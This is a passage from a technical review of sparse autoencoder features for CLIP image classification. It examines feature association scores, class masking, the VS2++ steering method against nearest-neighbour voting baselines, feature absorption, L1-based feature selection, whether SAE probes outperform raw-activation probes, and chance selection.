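Red paint has the largest $\Delta_i$ but contributes nothing, because its push $g_i$ is zero. Association is therefore best used to find candidate features. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) used it this way for a classifier of aircraft models, examining features by activation strength and class selectivity, then suppressing a selected few and measuring how the class scores and margins changed.

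### Which classes to compare

The result of a contrast depends on what we compare the class with. Grass is slightly less common among tractors than among mowers, but CIFAR-100 also includes lamps, sharks and bowls, which rarely appear with grass. If the grass feature fires on 20% of images from all other classes combined, its difference in firing is +70 percentage points, and it looks like one of the best tractor features. It would help distinguish tractors from lamps, but CLIP doesn't confuse those classes.

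Chatzoudis and colleagues found a feature of this kind in their SAE for bird photographs. The images that activate it most strongly show birds with grey upperparts and white underparts, and most are of four gull species (Western, California, Herring and Slaty-backed). The feature is strongly associated with each of the four relative to all 200 species, but it is of little use for telling them apart.

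Lim and colleagues use a second statistic, the spread of a feature's label numbers, to help recognise features shared by a class and its nearest rivals. ImageNet's labels follow a hierarchy of meanings, so this spread roughly indicates how closely related the feature's classes are. A dog feature fires on many breeds, so its entropy is high but its label spread is low. A feature for the colour blue fires on unrelated things, so both are high.

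For correcting mistakes, the useful contrast is between the correct class and the class CLIP is most likely to choose instead. This rival varies by image. A tractor may look like a lawn mower in a field and like a pickup truck on a road. With 100 classes there are 4,950 pairs, so a method has to either store a contrast for each pair or find each image's likely rivals when classifying it.

### Keeping and removing a class's features

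Lim and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether the features that are common in a class affect how CLIP classifies that class's images. They used an SAE they call PatchSAE, which has 49,152 features and reads the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16. Most of the SAEs discussed so far encode only the class token, but PatchSAE also encodes each of the 196 image patches separately, so it shows where in the image a feature fires.

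Lim and colleagues count a feature as active in a patch if its activation there is above 0.2. The number of active patches is the feature's score for the image, and the sum over all training images of a class is its score for the class:

$$A_i(\text{class}) = \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{class}} \big(\text{number of patches } j \text{ in image } n \text{ with } c_{n,j,i} > 0.2\big)$$

This score reflects how often a feature fires, but it favours features that cover a large area. Suppose that, out of 100 tractor images, the grass feature fires on 90 and covers 100 patches each time, while the wheel feature fires on 85 and covers 15 patches each time. Grass then scores 9,000 and the wheel 1,275.

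For each class, Lim and colleagues took the $k$ features with the highest scores and made two masks, one that sets all other features to zero and one that sets only these $k$ to zero. They decoded the masked features, replaced CLIP's own activations with the result, and ran the rest of the model to classify the images. The original model classified 68.25% of images correctly. With all features kept, accuracy was 64.82%, so reconstruction alone lowered it by 3.4 points. With no features kept, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as giving one constant answer on 1,000 classes.

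Between these limits, the class masks strongly affected accuracy, which rose steadily as Lim and colleagues kept more of a class's top features and fell as they removed more. They repeated the test with the same number of random features, and with the features most active over the whole dataset. Neither set had much effect until it was large.

The random features are a weak comparison. On average, about 149 of the 49,152 features (0.3%) are active in a patch, so removing 100 features at random removes less than one active feature per patch on average. The dataset-level mask is a better comparison because its features fire often. Removing them still had little effect, which suggests that class masks work because of features that are more common in the class than elsewhere, even though the masks are built without comparing classes.

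Each class has its own mask, so the experiment needs a rule for choosing which mask to apply to a test image. Lim and colleagues do not state the rule, but they describe the selected features as those that are frequent in images with the same true class. If each image gets the mask of its true class, the experiment is a diagnostic and not a usable classifier, because the mask already contains information about the answer. For example, keeping only the features common in tractor images removes most of the evidence for classes that share little with tractors, while removing those features leaves mainly evidence for other classes. In practice, the mask would have to be chosen using CLIP's own prediction, which would tend to confirm that prediction whether or not it was right.

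The masks also test a choice among 1,000 classes, most of which have little in common. Frequency may work less well between close rivals. On image A, keeping the two most frequent tractor features, grass and the wheel, gives a margin of

$$-0.5 - 0.6 + 0.6 = -0.5$$

which is worse than the original −0.1. Keeping the two features with the largest difference in firing, the wheel and red paint, gives +0.1 and corrects the answer.

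### The same features with better answers

Lim and colleagues also found that a classifier can improve a lot while its features keep the same associations. They compared ordinary CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, a method that learns a few extra input tokens for both encoders from a small number of labelled images. MaPLe doesn't change CLIP's weights, so the same SAE can encode activations from both versions.

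On Flowers102, a benchmark of flower species, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1% on the classes it had trained on. An average of 10.8 features per class were highly active both before and after, while only 0.01 per class became highly active and 0.01 dropped out. Of the eleven datasets, EuroSAT had the largest change in highly active features. On EuroSAT, an average of 6.9 features per class stayed highly active, 4.1 became highly active and 0.5 dropped out, while accuracy rose from 42.6% to 73.1%.

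Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes how existing features connect to the classes. In the linear formula, the activations $c_i$ stay nearly the same and the pushes $g_i$ change. An association score uses only the activations, so on Flowers102 it would rank features almost identically for a classifier with 56% accuracy and one with 88%. However, Lim and colleagues trained the SAE on ordinary CLIP, so it may have no feature for something that only the adapted model represents.

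### VS2++: a contrast for each image

VS2++, the second method of Chatzoudis and colleagues, looks for the likely rivals of each test image separately. It needs a stored collection of training images, which may be unlabelled, and works as follows:

1. Find the 50 training images most similar to the test image, using DINOv2, an image model from Meta that learned from images alone, without captions.
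2. Let CLIP classify each of these neighbours. Its guess is the neighbour's pseudo-label.
3. Put the neighbours with one particular pseudo-label in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
4. Average the features of each group, subtract the negative average from the positive one, and decode the difference into a steering vector.
5. Steer the test image with this vector as in VS2, and classify the result.

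Chatzoudis and colleagues write step 4 in terms of VS2. Each neighbour $n$ has its own VS2 vector, $(\gamma - 1)\sum_i c_{n,i}\,d_i$. Averaging these within the groups and subtracting gives

$$v = (\gamma - 1)\sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \bar{c}_i^{\,+} - \bar{c}_i^{\,-}$$

where $\bar{c}_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar{c}_i^{\,-}$ are the mean activations of feature $i$ in the positive and negative groups. So VS2++ weights every feature by its difference in mean activation, the third score in the table above. But the groups contain only images that resemble the test image, so the negative group tends to consist of close rivals. Few sharks or lamps will appear among the neighbours of a tractor.

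CLIP misclassifies image B, the tractor in the large field, and uniform amplification made this mistake worse. If the image's positive neighbours have the average features of tractors and its negative neighbours those of mowers, adding $\sum_i \Delta_i d_i$ once raises the margin by 0.67. Adding it 1.5 times raises the margin by 1.0, from −0.7 to +0.3, and CLIP then classifies the image as a tractor.

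Red paint gets the largest increase of the four features. This doesn't harm the choice between tractor and mower, but it might raise the score of another class with red objects, such as poppies. VS2++ can also add features that are not active on the test image. For example, an image of a tractor without a cab still receives some of the cab feature, because other tractors have cabs.

### Which neighbours are positive

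Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the positive group in two ways. In their equations, it consists of the neighbours whose pseudo-label matches CLIP's guess for the test image, but in their account of the experiments, it consists of the neighbours with the most frequent pseudo-label. These are usually the same images, but they differ when the neighbours disagree with CLIP's guess, which is when VS2++ could correct a mistake.

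Suppose CLIP wrongly classifies image A as a lawn mower, and classifies 30 of its neighbours as tractors and 20 as lawn mowers. If the positive group consists of the neighbours with the same predicted label as A, it contains the 20 lawn mowers, and steering pushes A further towards the wrong class. If it consists of the neighbours with the most frequent label, steering pushes A towards "tractor".

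If the readout is linear and reconstruction is perfect, the matching rule can never switch the answer from one pseudo-label to the other when the neighbours have only two. Neighbours that CLIP labels mowers have negative margins, and those it labels tractors have positive ones. The average "mower" minus the average "tractor" therefore has a negative margin, and adding any positive multiple of it to image A makes that image's margin more negative. With more than two labels the answer can change, but there is no reason to expect the changes to be corrections. VS2++ gained about 15 points on CIFAR-100 with pseudo-labels, which is hard to explain under the matching rule, so the experiments very probably used the most frequent label instead.

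The same ambiguity affects the oracle version, which uses true labels in place of pseudo-labels to estimate an upper limit. Its positive group could contain the neighbours with the most common true label, which would make it an ordinary method that relies on labelled training data, or the neighbours that share the test image's true label, which would mean it uses the label it is supposed to predict. The results on birds suggest the first reading, since the oracle version reached only 62% there, while another experiment that did use the true class reached 91%.

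### Results and baselines

The table shows changes in accuracy relative to zero-shot CLIP, in percentage points. Weighted retrieval mixes the test image's embedding with a similarity-weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings. The CLIP-space difference is VS2++ without the SAE. It averages the CLIP embeddings of each group and subtracts one average from the other.

| Method | CIFAR-100 B/32 | CIFAR-100 B/16 | CUB-200 B/32 | CUB-200 B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet B/16 |
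|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted retrieval | +15.36 | +5.82 | +6.56 | +5.59 | +15.89 | +6.75 |
| CLIP-space difference, pseudo-labels | +16.15 | +15.01 | −3.87 | −1.11 | +17.42 | +15.71 |
| VS2++, pseudo-labels | +16.04 | +15.18 | +1.05 | +1.96 | +15.48 | +15.84 |
| VS2++, oracle labels | +20.88 | +21.44 | +7.08 | +6.85 | +16.63 | +20.47 |

These gains are much larger than those of VS2, which were at most 4.12 points. They are also sensitive to label quality. With ViT-B/16, replacing true labels with pseudo-labels cut the gain from 21.44 to 15.18 points on CIFAR-100 and from 6.85 to 1.96 points on the bird dataset.

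With pseudo-labels, VS2++ beat the CLIP-space difference in four of six cases, by 4.9 and 3.1 points on the birds and by less than 0.2 points in the other two. The CLIP-space difference won narrowly on CIFAR-100 and by 1.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet, both with ViT-B/32. With oracle labels, its lead on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32 was much larger, with a gain of 23.74 points compared with 16.63 for VS2++.

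Chatzoudis and colleagues list weighted retrieval among the oracle results, but their formula for it contains no labels. If weighted retrieval used no labels, it is a fairer comparison for pseudo-label VS2++. It beat pseudo-label VS2++ by 5.5 and 3.6 points on the bird images. On Tiny-ImageNet, it worked best when it ignored the test image's own embedding and used only the neighbours.

### What the autoencoder adds

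It is tempting to credit the gain of VS2++ over VS2 to its selection of features. The algebra gives reason to doubt this. The decoder is linear, so decoding a difference of averages gives the same result as averaging the reconstructions and subtracting:

$$v = (\gamma - 1)\,\big(\bar{\tilde{x}}^{\,+} - \bar{\tilde{x}}^{\,-}\big)$$

The centre $b_{pre}$ cancels. If the SAE reconstructs perfectly, $\bar{\tilde{x}}^{\,+}$ is the average activation $\bar{x}^{\,+}$ of the positive group, and likewise for the negative group. The steering vector then equals the difference of group means, so any SAE with perfect reconstruction gives the same vector, whatever features it uses to describe that difference.

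A real SAE makes errors, so its vector differs from the plain one by the difference between the two groups' average reconstruction errors. The results suggest that removing this part of the group difference can help or harm. It had almost no effect in three of the four cases outside the birds. It did harm on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, where plain reconstruction had already lowered CLIP's score by 20 points.

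On the bird dataset, the filter may have removed noise, or it may only have shortened the steering vector. Many pseudo-labels there are wrong, and a weaker push in a wrong direction does less damage. Comparing the two methods over a range of steering strengths would help separate these explanations.

VS2++ has no step that keeps some features and discards others. With such a step, the SAE would affect the result even if its reconstruction were perfect. The step could keep only the ten features with the largest $\Delta_i$, for example, or only those whose push $g_i$ favours the positive class. In the tractor example, the second rule would drop red paint. If steering with the selected features beat the plain difference of means, that would be direct evidence that selection helps.

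### What the neighbours add

The neighbours add information that CLIP did not get from the test image. The simplest way to use it is to give the test image the most common label among its neighbours. Such a vote needs no SAE or steering, and Chatzoudis and colleagues do not include one among their baselines.

Doerrich, Archut and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of vote on CIFAR-100 in *Integrating kNN with Foundation Models for Adaptable and Privacy-Aware Image Classification*. They used the true labels of the ten most similar training images and tried several models for measuring similarity.

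| Method on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 | 63.96% |
| Vote, neighbours found with CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% |
| VS2++ with pseudo-labels, ViT-B/16 | 79.14% |
| VS2++ with oracle labels, ViT-B/16 | 85.40% |
| Vote, neighbours found with DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 87.2% |
| Vote, neighbours found with DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 88.3% |

A plain vote among DINOv2's neighbours was more accurate than the oracle version of VS2++. A vote among CLIP's neighbours was about 19 points less accurate than the DINOv2 vote, though both used true labels. So DINOv2 is much better than CLIP at finding CIFAR-100 images of the same class, which could account for most of VS2++'s gain on that dataset.

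A method that uses only neighbours found with CLIP gains much less. Stojnić, Kalantidis and Tolias (2024), in *Label Propagation for Zero-shot Classification with Vision-Language Models*, link each unlabelled image to its nearest images and nearest class names, then spread class scores along the links. With CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised average accuracy over twelve datasets from 71.9% to 73.3%. The comparison is rough because Chatzoudis and colleagues used different datasets.

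DINOv2 also appears to help CLIP without any neighbours. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (Kim, Hwang and Cho, 2026) averages CLIP's class scores with scores computed from DINOv2. On corrupted versions of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method was 3.5 to 4.8 points more accurate than the best competing method based on CLIP. The method also adjusts CLIP during testing, so DINOv2 accounts for only part of the gain.

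None of these studies measured a vote with pseudo-labels, which we would need to compare with the realistic version of VS2++. Such a vote could correct CLIP's mistakes, though. CLIP with ViT-B/32 recognises 55% of tractors, so if all 50 neighbours of a tractor are tractors, it should label about 27 of them correctly. The other 23 may be split between lawn mowers and several other classes. "Tractor" would then usually win the vote, even for a test image that CLIP gets wrong.

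VS2++ with the most frequent label is close to a vote among the test image's neighbours. As the steering strength grows, the steering vector outweighs the image's own activation, until the prediction depends only on the neighbours. At moderate strength, the image still affects the prediction, which may help when the neighbours are unreliable. A fair test would compare VS2++ with the vote, using the same neighbours and pseudo-labels.

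The number of neighbours also affects accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried 10, 25, 50 and 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet rose with the number, though only slightly beyond 50, while on the bird dataset CUB-200 it stayed flat or fell a little. They suggest that similar species add noise. Dataset size is probably part of the reason. CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species, compared with 500 per class in CIFAR-100, so at least 20 of any 50 neighbours in CUB-200 must show a different species.

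### Gains and losses by class

On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, VS2++ raised accuracy from 48% to 91% on spiders, from 45% to 84% on tigers, and from 55% to 96% on tractors. Chatzoudis and colleagues elsewhere give the starting accuracies as 53% for spiders and 48% for tigers. CLIP had mostly mistaken the spiders for bees and the tigers for lions. As with VS2, Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret these gains as a sign that steering separates close rivals.

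A vote among neighbours would produce the same pattern and would also explain the losses. Accuracy fell from 6% to 2% on rays, from 18% to 13% on porcupines and from 18% to 15% on mice. If CLIP recognises 6% of rays, it will label only about three of 50 neighbouring rays correctly, and the wrong label it gives rays most often will win the vote. VS2++ then pushes even the correctly classified rays towards that label.

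Low accuracy doesn't always have this effect. Accuracy rose from 24% to 65% for possums and from 27% to 68% for caterpillars. The correct label only needs more neighbours than any other label, so a dozen out of 50 can be enough if the mistakes are spread over many classes. The method therefore probably works best where CLIP's mistakes are varied, and does harm where CLIP makes the same mistake every time. Comparing the gain for each class with how often CLIP's most common wrong answer occurs could test this.

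### Steering towards the true class

Chatzoudis and colleagues report much higher accuracy from a further experiment, in which they steered each test image with a vector for its true class. To make each class's vector, they averaged the features of its "prototypes", the ten images that CLIP classified with the highest confidence. With this steering, CLIP correctly classified 97.5% of the CIFAR-100 images, 91.04% of the bird images and 90.1% of the Tiny-ImageNet images.

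Choosing the vector requires knowing the image's true class, so these figures do not measure ordinary classification accuracy. The same method works without an SAE. Adding a large enough multiple of the true class's text embedding $t_y$ to the image embedding makes CLIP right every time, because $t_y$ has a higher dot product with itself than with any other text embedding of length one. The prototypes also have an advantage because they average the embeddings of images CLIP is most confident about. Those embeddings already point towards the class's text embedding and away from the others, so their average tends to do the same.

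The experiment shows that some combination of SAE features can push CLIP towards nearly any given class. It doesn't provide a way to choose that class. Choosing the class CLIP already predicts would mostly reinforce the prediction, as happens with the matching rule in VS2++.

The prototype vectors of different classes are often quite distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 on CIFAR-100. For close rivals they overlap heavily. The similarity is 0.91 for beetle and cockroach, 0.89 for mouse and shrew, and 0.84 for dolphin and shark. Steering towards "beetle" therefore also raises the score for "cockroach". If both vectors have length one, the difference between them has a length of only

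$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.91} \approx 0.42$$

compared with 1.24 for a pair of average similarity. Most of what the SAE finds in a typical beetle is also present in a typical cockroach, and only the small remainder can help to tell them apart.

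## Features that repeat or complete one another

Association scores rate each feature on its own. If two features fire on the same images, they get the same score, but the second adds nothing to the first. Another feature may score low and still be worth keeping because it fires on images that the others miss. So the ten features with the highest scores may not be the ten that work best together.

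### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, distinguish two degrees of relevance. Both are defined in terms of the best possible classifier, which uses the true probability of each class given the features. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes this classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone does no harm, but adding it to some smaller set of features would help. All other features are irrelevant.

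Duplicate features are only weakly relevant. Suppose an SAE has a "large rear wheel" feature and a "tractor tyre" feature that always fire together. Removing either one doesn't hurt classification, because the other carries the same information, but removing both does. Anyone pruning seemingly dispensable features therefore has to remove them one at a time and recheck the rest after each removal.

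Two features can also be informative only together. In an example from Kohavi and John, an input belongs to the class if exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing one feature leaves the chance of a correct guess at 50%, but knowing both determines the class. Both features are strongly relevant, yet any score that rates each feature alone gives both a zero.

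No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, so this example matters less for CLIP, whose last step is linear. A linear step can still benefit from a feature that is useless alone. Suppose the activation of a wheel feature equals the brightness of the photograph (0, 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely), plus 1 if the photograph shows a tractor. A second feature measures only brightness. A classifier using only the wheel feature gets at most 62.5% of images right, because most of the feature's values occur in both classes. The brightness feature alone is useless, with the same average for tractors and mowers. But the wheel feature minus the brightness feature is always 1 for tractors and 0 for mowers. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, construct a similar case and warn that screening features one by one can discard useful ones like this.

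They also show that features which look redundant may not be, and that only perfectly correlated features are truly redundant. For example, two features might each separate the same two classes, with independent random noise in each feature. If the class averages are −1 and +1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, either feature alone classifies 84% of cases correctly. Their sum classifies 92% correctly because the noise partly cancels.

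The best set of features also depends on the classifier that will use it. Kohavi and John give an example in which an input belongs to the class if it has feature 3, or if it has both feature 1 and feature 2. All three features are strongly relevant, but a classifier that can only check whether every feature on a list is present does best with feature 3 alone, at 87.5% accuracy. CLIP's zero-shot classifier cannot learn to subtract brightness from the wheel feature, because the text embeddings fix the push $g_i$ of every feature in advance.

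### Splitting and absorption

SAEs tend to produce both duplicate features and features that complete one another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in language models using the task of naming a word's first letter, for which the right answers are known. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on the model's activations, then looked for SAE features that identify the same letter.

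An SAE sometimes splits one concept between several features. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has a feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They count an extra feature as part of the split if it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines how often the probe's detections are correct with how many true cases it catches. Splitting is fairly harmless, because the parts are easy to recognise and can be selected together.

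Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over a general feature's role on some inputs, is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model has a feature that appears to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires instead. The "starts with S" component of the "short" feature's decoder direction is only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that component to the activation. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero, the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" suffered far more than when they zeroed any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, zeroing it had no significant effect.

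This happens because SAEs are trained to use few features at a time. The word "short" always starts with "S", so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would need both to represent the word. If the direction of the "short" feature also includes "starts with S", the SAE can leave the general feature inactive and reconstruct the input just as well with one fewer active feature.

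Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from four known features. When the four fired independently, an SAE recovered them all perfectly. When one could fire only together with another, the SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including top-k SAEs, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, confirms that absorption gets worse with width for most designs. It got only slightly worse in the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features at several levels at once.

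These experiments used language models, but the explanation requires only a sparse code and concepts that form a hierarchy, as image classes often do. For example, every Western gull is a gull, and every gull is a bird.

### A fifth of the gulls

Suppose an SAE for bird photographs has a general gull feature that fires on 80 of 100 gull images. The other 20 images show one distinctive species, and a feature for that species has absorbed the general one. A third feature, for grey backs, fires on 75 of the general feature's 80 images. None of the three fires on other birds.

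| Feature | Gull images it fires on, of 100 | Images the general gull feature misses |
|---|---|---|
| General gull | 80 | – |
| Grey back | 75 | 0 |
| Single species | 20 | 20 |

The general feature alone misses a fifth of the class's examples. Adding grey back, the feature with the next best score, recovers none of them, while adding the species feature, which has by far the lowest score, recovers them all. The general feature and the species feature never fire together within the class, so their strong negative correlation is a sign that they complete each other.

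Steering with only the general feature has the same gap. Amplifying or suppressing it has no effect on the 20 gull images where it is inactive. To find the missing feature, we could set aside the images that the general feature covers and score all features again on the rest. Guyon and Elisseeff call this kind of procedure forward selection, since each step adds the feature that most improves the current set.

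The pushes $g_i$ can also help us detect absorption. If the species feature has absorbed the general one, its decoder direction is roughly the sum of a general gull direction and a species direction. Its push towards "gull" then includes the general push, even if we would name the feature after the species, judging by the images that activate it.

### Selecting features jointly

With thousands of features, testing all possible sets is out of the question. A common shortcut is to train a probe with a penalty that removes most features. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use it to find SAE features that distinguish, for example, civil from uncivil comments at city council meetings. They work with three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the procedure would be the same for images:

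1. Rescale each feature to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Shortlist the features with the largest difference in mean activation between the two classes. Feldman and colleagues try shortlists of 16 to 256 features.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the shortlist, and choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means testing each strength on data left out of the fit.
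4. Rank the features by the size of their weights.
5. Repeat this for the different fits, and rank each feature by its median position.

Write $z_{n,i}$ for the rescaled activation of feature $i$ on image $n$, and $y_n$ for the label, +1 or −1. With $N$ images, the regression in step 3 minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log\Big(1+e^{-y_n(\beta_0+\sum_i \beta_i z_{n,i})}\Big)+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

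The first term is small when the probe is confident and correct. The second adds $\lambda$ for each unit of weight. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if moving its weight away from zero would reduce the first term faster than it increases the second. Many weights are therefore exactly zero.

In the gull example, the general feature gets a large weight. Once that feature is in the model, grey back has little left to explain, while the species feature still explains 20 images. The regression can therefore select the species feature over grey back, even though grey back has the better score. It can also give the brightness feature from the earlier example a negative weight.

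The penalty is less helpful with near-duplicates. If two features are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. If the best sum is 0.6, the penalty is $0.6\lambda$ whether one feature gets all the weight or each gets 0.3, so the objective does not determine how to divide it. If one feature is slightly better, it tends to get nearly all the weight and the other none. Changing a few training images can reverse the outcome. A weight of zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. A penalty on squared weights would favour the even split, since $0.3^2 + 0.3^2$ is half of $0.6^2$, but it would rarely set any weight to exactly zero.

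One reason to check which features persist across fits is that L1 weights are biased and depend on the number of features in the regression, as Feldman and colleagues point out. A feature that ranks high in many fits is a safer choice than one that ranks high only once. But persistence can underrate duplicates. If each of two duplicates is selected over the other in half of the fits, both get mediocre median ranks, even though one of them was necessary in every fit. It would be better to group features that fire on the same images and count how often any member of the group is selected.

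Guyon and Elisseeff recommend repeating the whole selection on random subsamples of the data to check whether the result depends on particular images. The SAE stays the same across these repeats. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a study in which two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A feature selected in every repeat can therefore be missing from another SAE trained on the same data.

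The shortlist in step 2 has the same weakness as single-feature scores. The brightness feature has a mean difference of zero, so it is left out of the regression. The species feature is included only if the shortlist is long enough. Rescaling helps it somewhat, because a feature that rarely fires has a small standard deviation. With equal numbers of gull and other-bird images, its score rises from a quarter of the general feature's to about two fifths. The loss may be small in practice. Karvonen and colleagues shortlist in the same way and cite earlier work in which the mean difference did about as well as more complex methods. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also uses this shortlist for its SAE probes.

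### Do SAE features make better probes?

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few of them should need fewer examples than one trained on raw activations, because it has fewer irrelevant directions to rule out. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no such advantage.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task they took the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of the text. The SAE probes were L1-penalised logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes, from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. The baselines were ordinary logistic regression, regression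 on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

With so many SAE probes to choose from, one would often score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a user who picks the best method for each task on validation data and then applies it to test data. They compared a user who has only the baselines with one who also has SAE probes.

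| Condition | What varied | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, slightly lower average AUC |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
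| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

Even a feature that seems to have a clear meaning can perform much worse on shifted data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. It was closer to a detector for the English expression than for the concept its name suggested. Kantamneni and colleagues also asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and kept only the top ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for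 another. Both gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

Earlier work had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the disagreement with their own results to weak baselines. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the tasks when they used each feature's activation at the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its highest activation anywhere in the text. But the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. Similarly, a probe on SAE features from all image patches needs a baseline that also uses all patches, not just the class token.

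Kantamneni and colleagues cite one later result in favour of SAEs. Probes that used all features across all tokens, recorded only as on or off, beat the baselines on safety-related tasks, but those baselines again used a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted features to on-off values in their own tests, it did not help much. Chanin, by contrast, cites a Google DeepMind report that also found SAE probes inferior on a safety-related task.

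SAEBench's results seem more favourable, but they compare SAE features with raw neurons. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the best one, two or five features for 35 tasks from five datasets. All the SAEs they tested did much better than probes on the same number of raw neurons, which scored 0.65. This is good evidence that a single feature is a better unit than a single neuron, but not that a few features are better than the whole activation, which an ordinary probe uses.

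Chanin found that the most reliable test in SAEBench was a version of sparse probing that used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. For one SAE with about 65,000 features, probes reached an accuracy of 76.3% with a single feature and 80.0% with five. Repeating the test with other random seeds changed these figures by only a few tenths of a point. On artificial activations with known features, SAEs that recovered the true features better also tended to score higher. But the test was no longer informative with 16 features. Nearly all trained SAEs then detected single true features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. A group of features can thus predict a label very well without any of them closely matching the concept behind it. Chanin also notes that SAEs with random features match trained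 ones on some tests, including sparse probing.

There is less evidence for image models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains linear classifiers on SAE features of ImageNet photographs and tests them on new photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult images. It concludes that the features generalise to such images, but SAEs have an advantage only if their features generalise better than the raw activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) finds that probes for 100 ImageNet classes are fairly accurate on both raw activations and SAE features, for CLIP and two other image models.

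The lack of an advantage makes sense because an SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and they may lose some. They can help only by making the information easier to learn. Raw activations therefore seem to be the better default when classification is the only goal.

SAE features are more useful for finding out what a probe relies on. In a task of distinguishing human texts from ChatGPT's, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single feature exposed many wrong labels. On the mislabelled examples, it agreed with the corrected labels more often than either a 128-feature SAE probe or logistic regression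 did. They could later make both discoveries with logistic regression, but they first noticed the problems through the ready-made SAE features.

To help choose which features to steer, an SAE probe only has to identify a small set that predicts the class nearly as well as a raw probe does. However, its weights show which features help predict the label, not how much CLIP's answer depends on them.

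### Selection by chance

The more features we test, the more of them will look relevant by accident. Suppose we compare the activation of every feature on tractors and on mowers, and accept a difference if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If none of the SAE's 16,384 features had anything to do with the choice, we would still expect to accept

$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$$

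of them. If 100 features were truly relevant and all of them passed, 814 irrelevant ones would pass as well, and 89% of the selection would be false.

Small samples make this worse. With seven images of each class, an irrelevant feature that fires on half of all images at random has a 1 in $2^{14}$ (1 in 16,384) chance of firing on all seven tractors and none of the seven mowers. An SAE with 16,384 such features would contain, on average, one that separates the two classes perfectly by luck. With 15 images of each class, about 12 of them would classify at least 80% of the images correctly. CUB-200 provides about 15 images per species if we use half of its training images for selection.

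The simplest remedy is to select features on one set of images and test them on another. Features that passed the first test by chance have no advantage on new images, so only about 41 of the 819 false positives above would pass a second test at the 5% level. The final test must use images that played no part in any earlier choice, including the choice of $\lambda$ or the shortlist's length. Kohavi and John describe an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features that determines a patient's diagnosis in the training data and picks the social security number, which is unique to each patient and therefore useless for diagnosing new ones.

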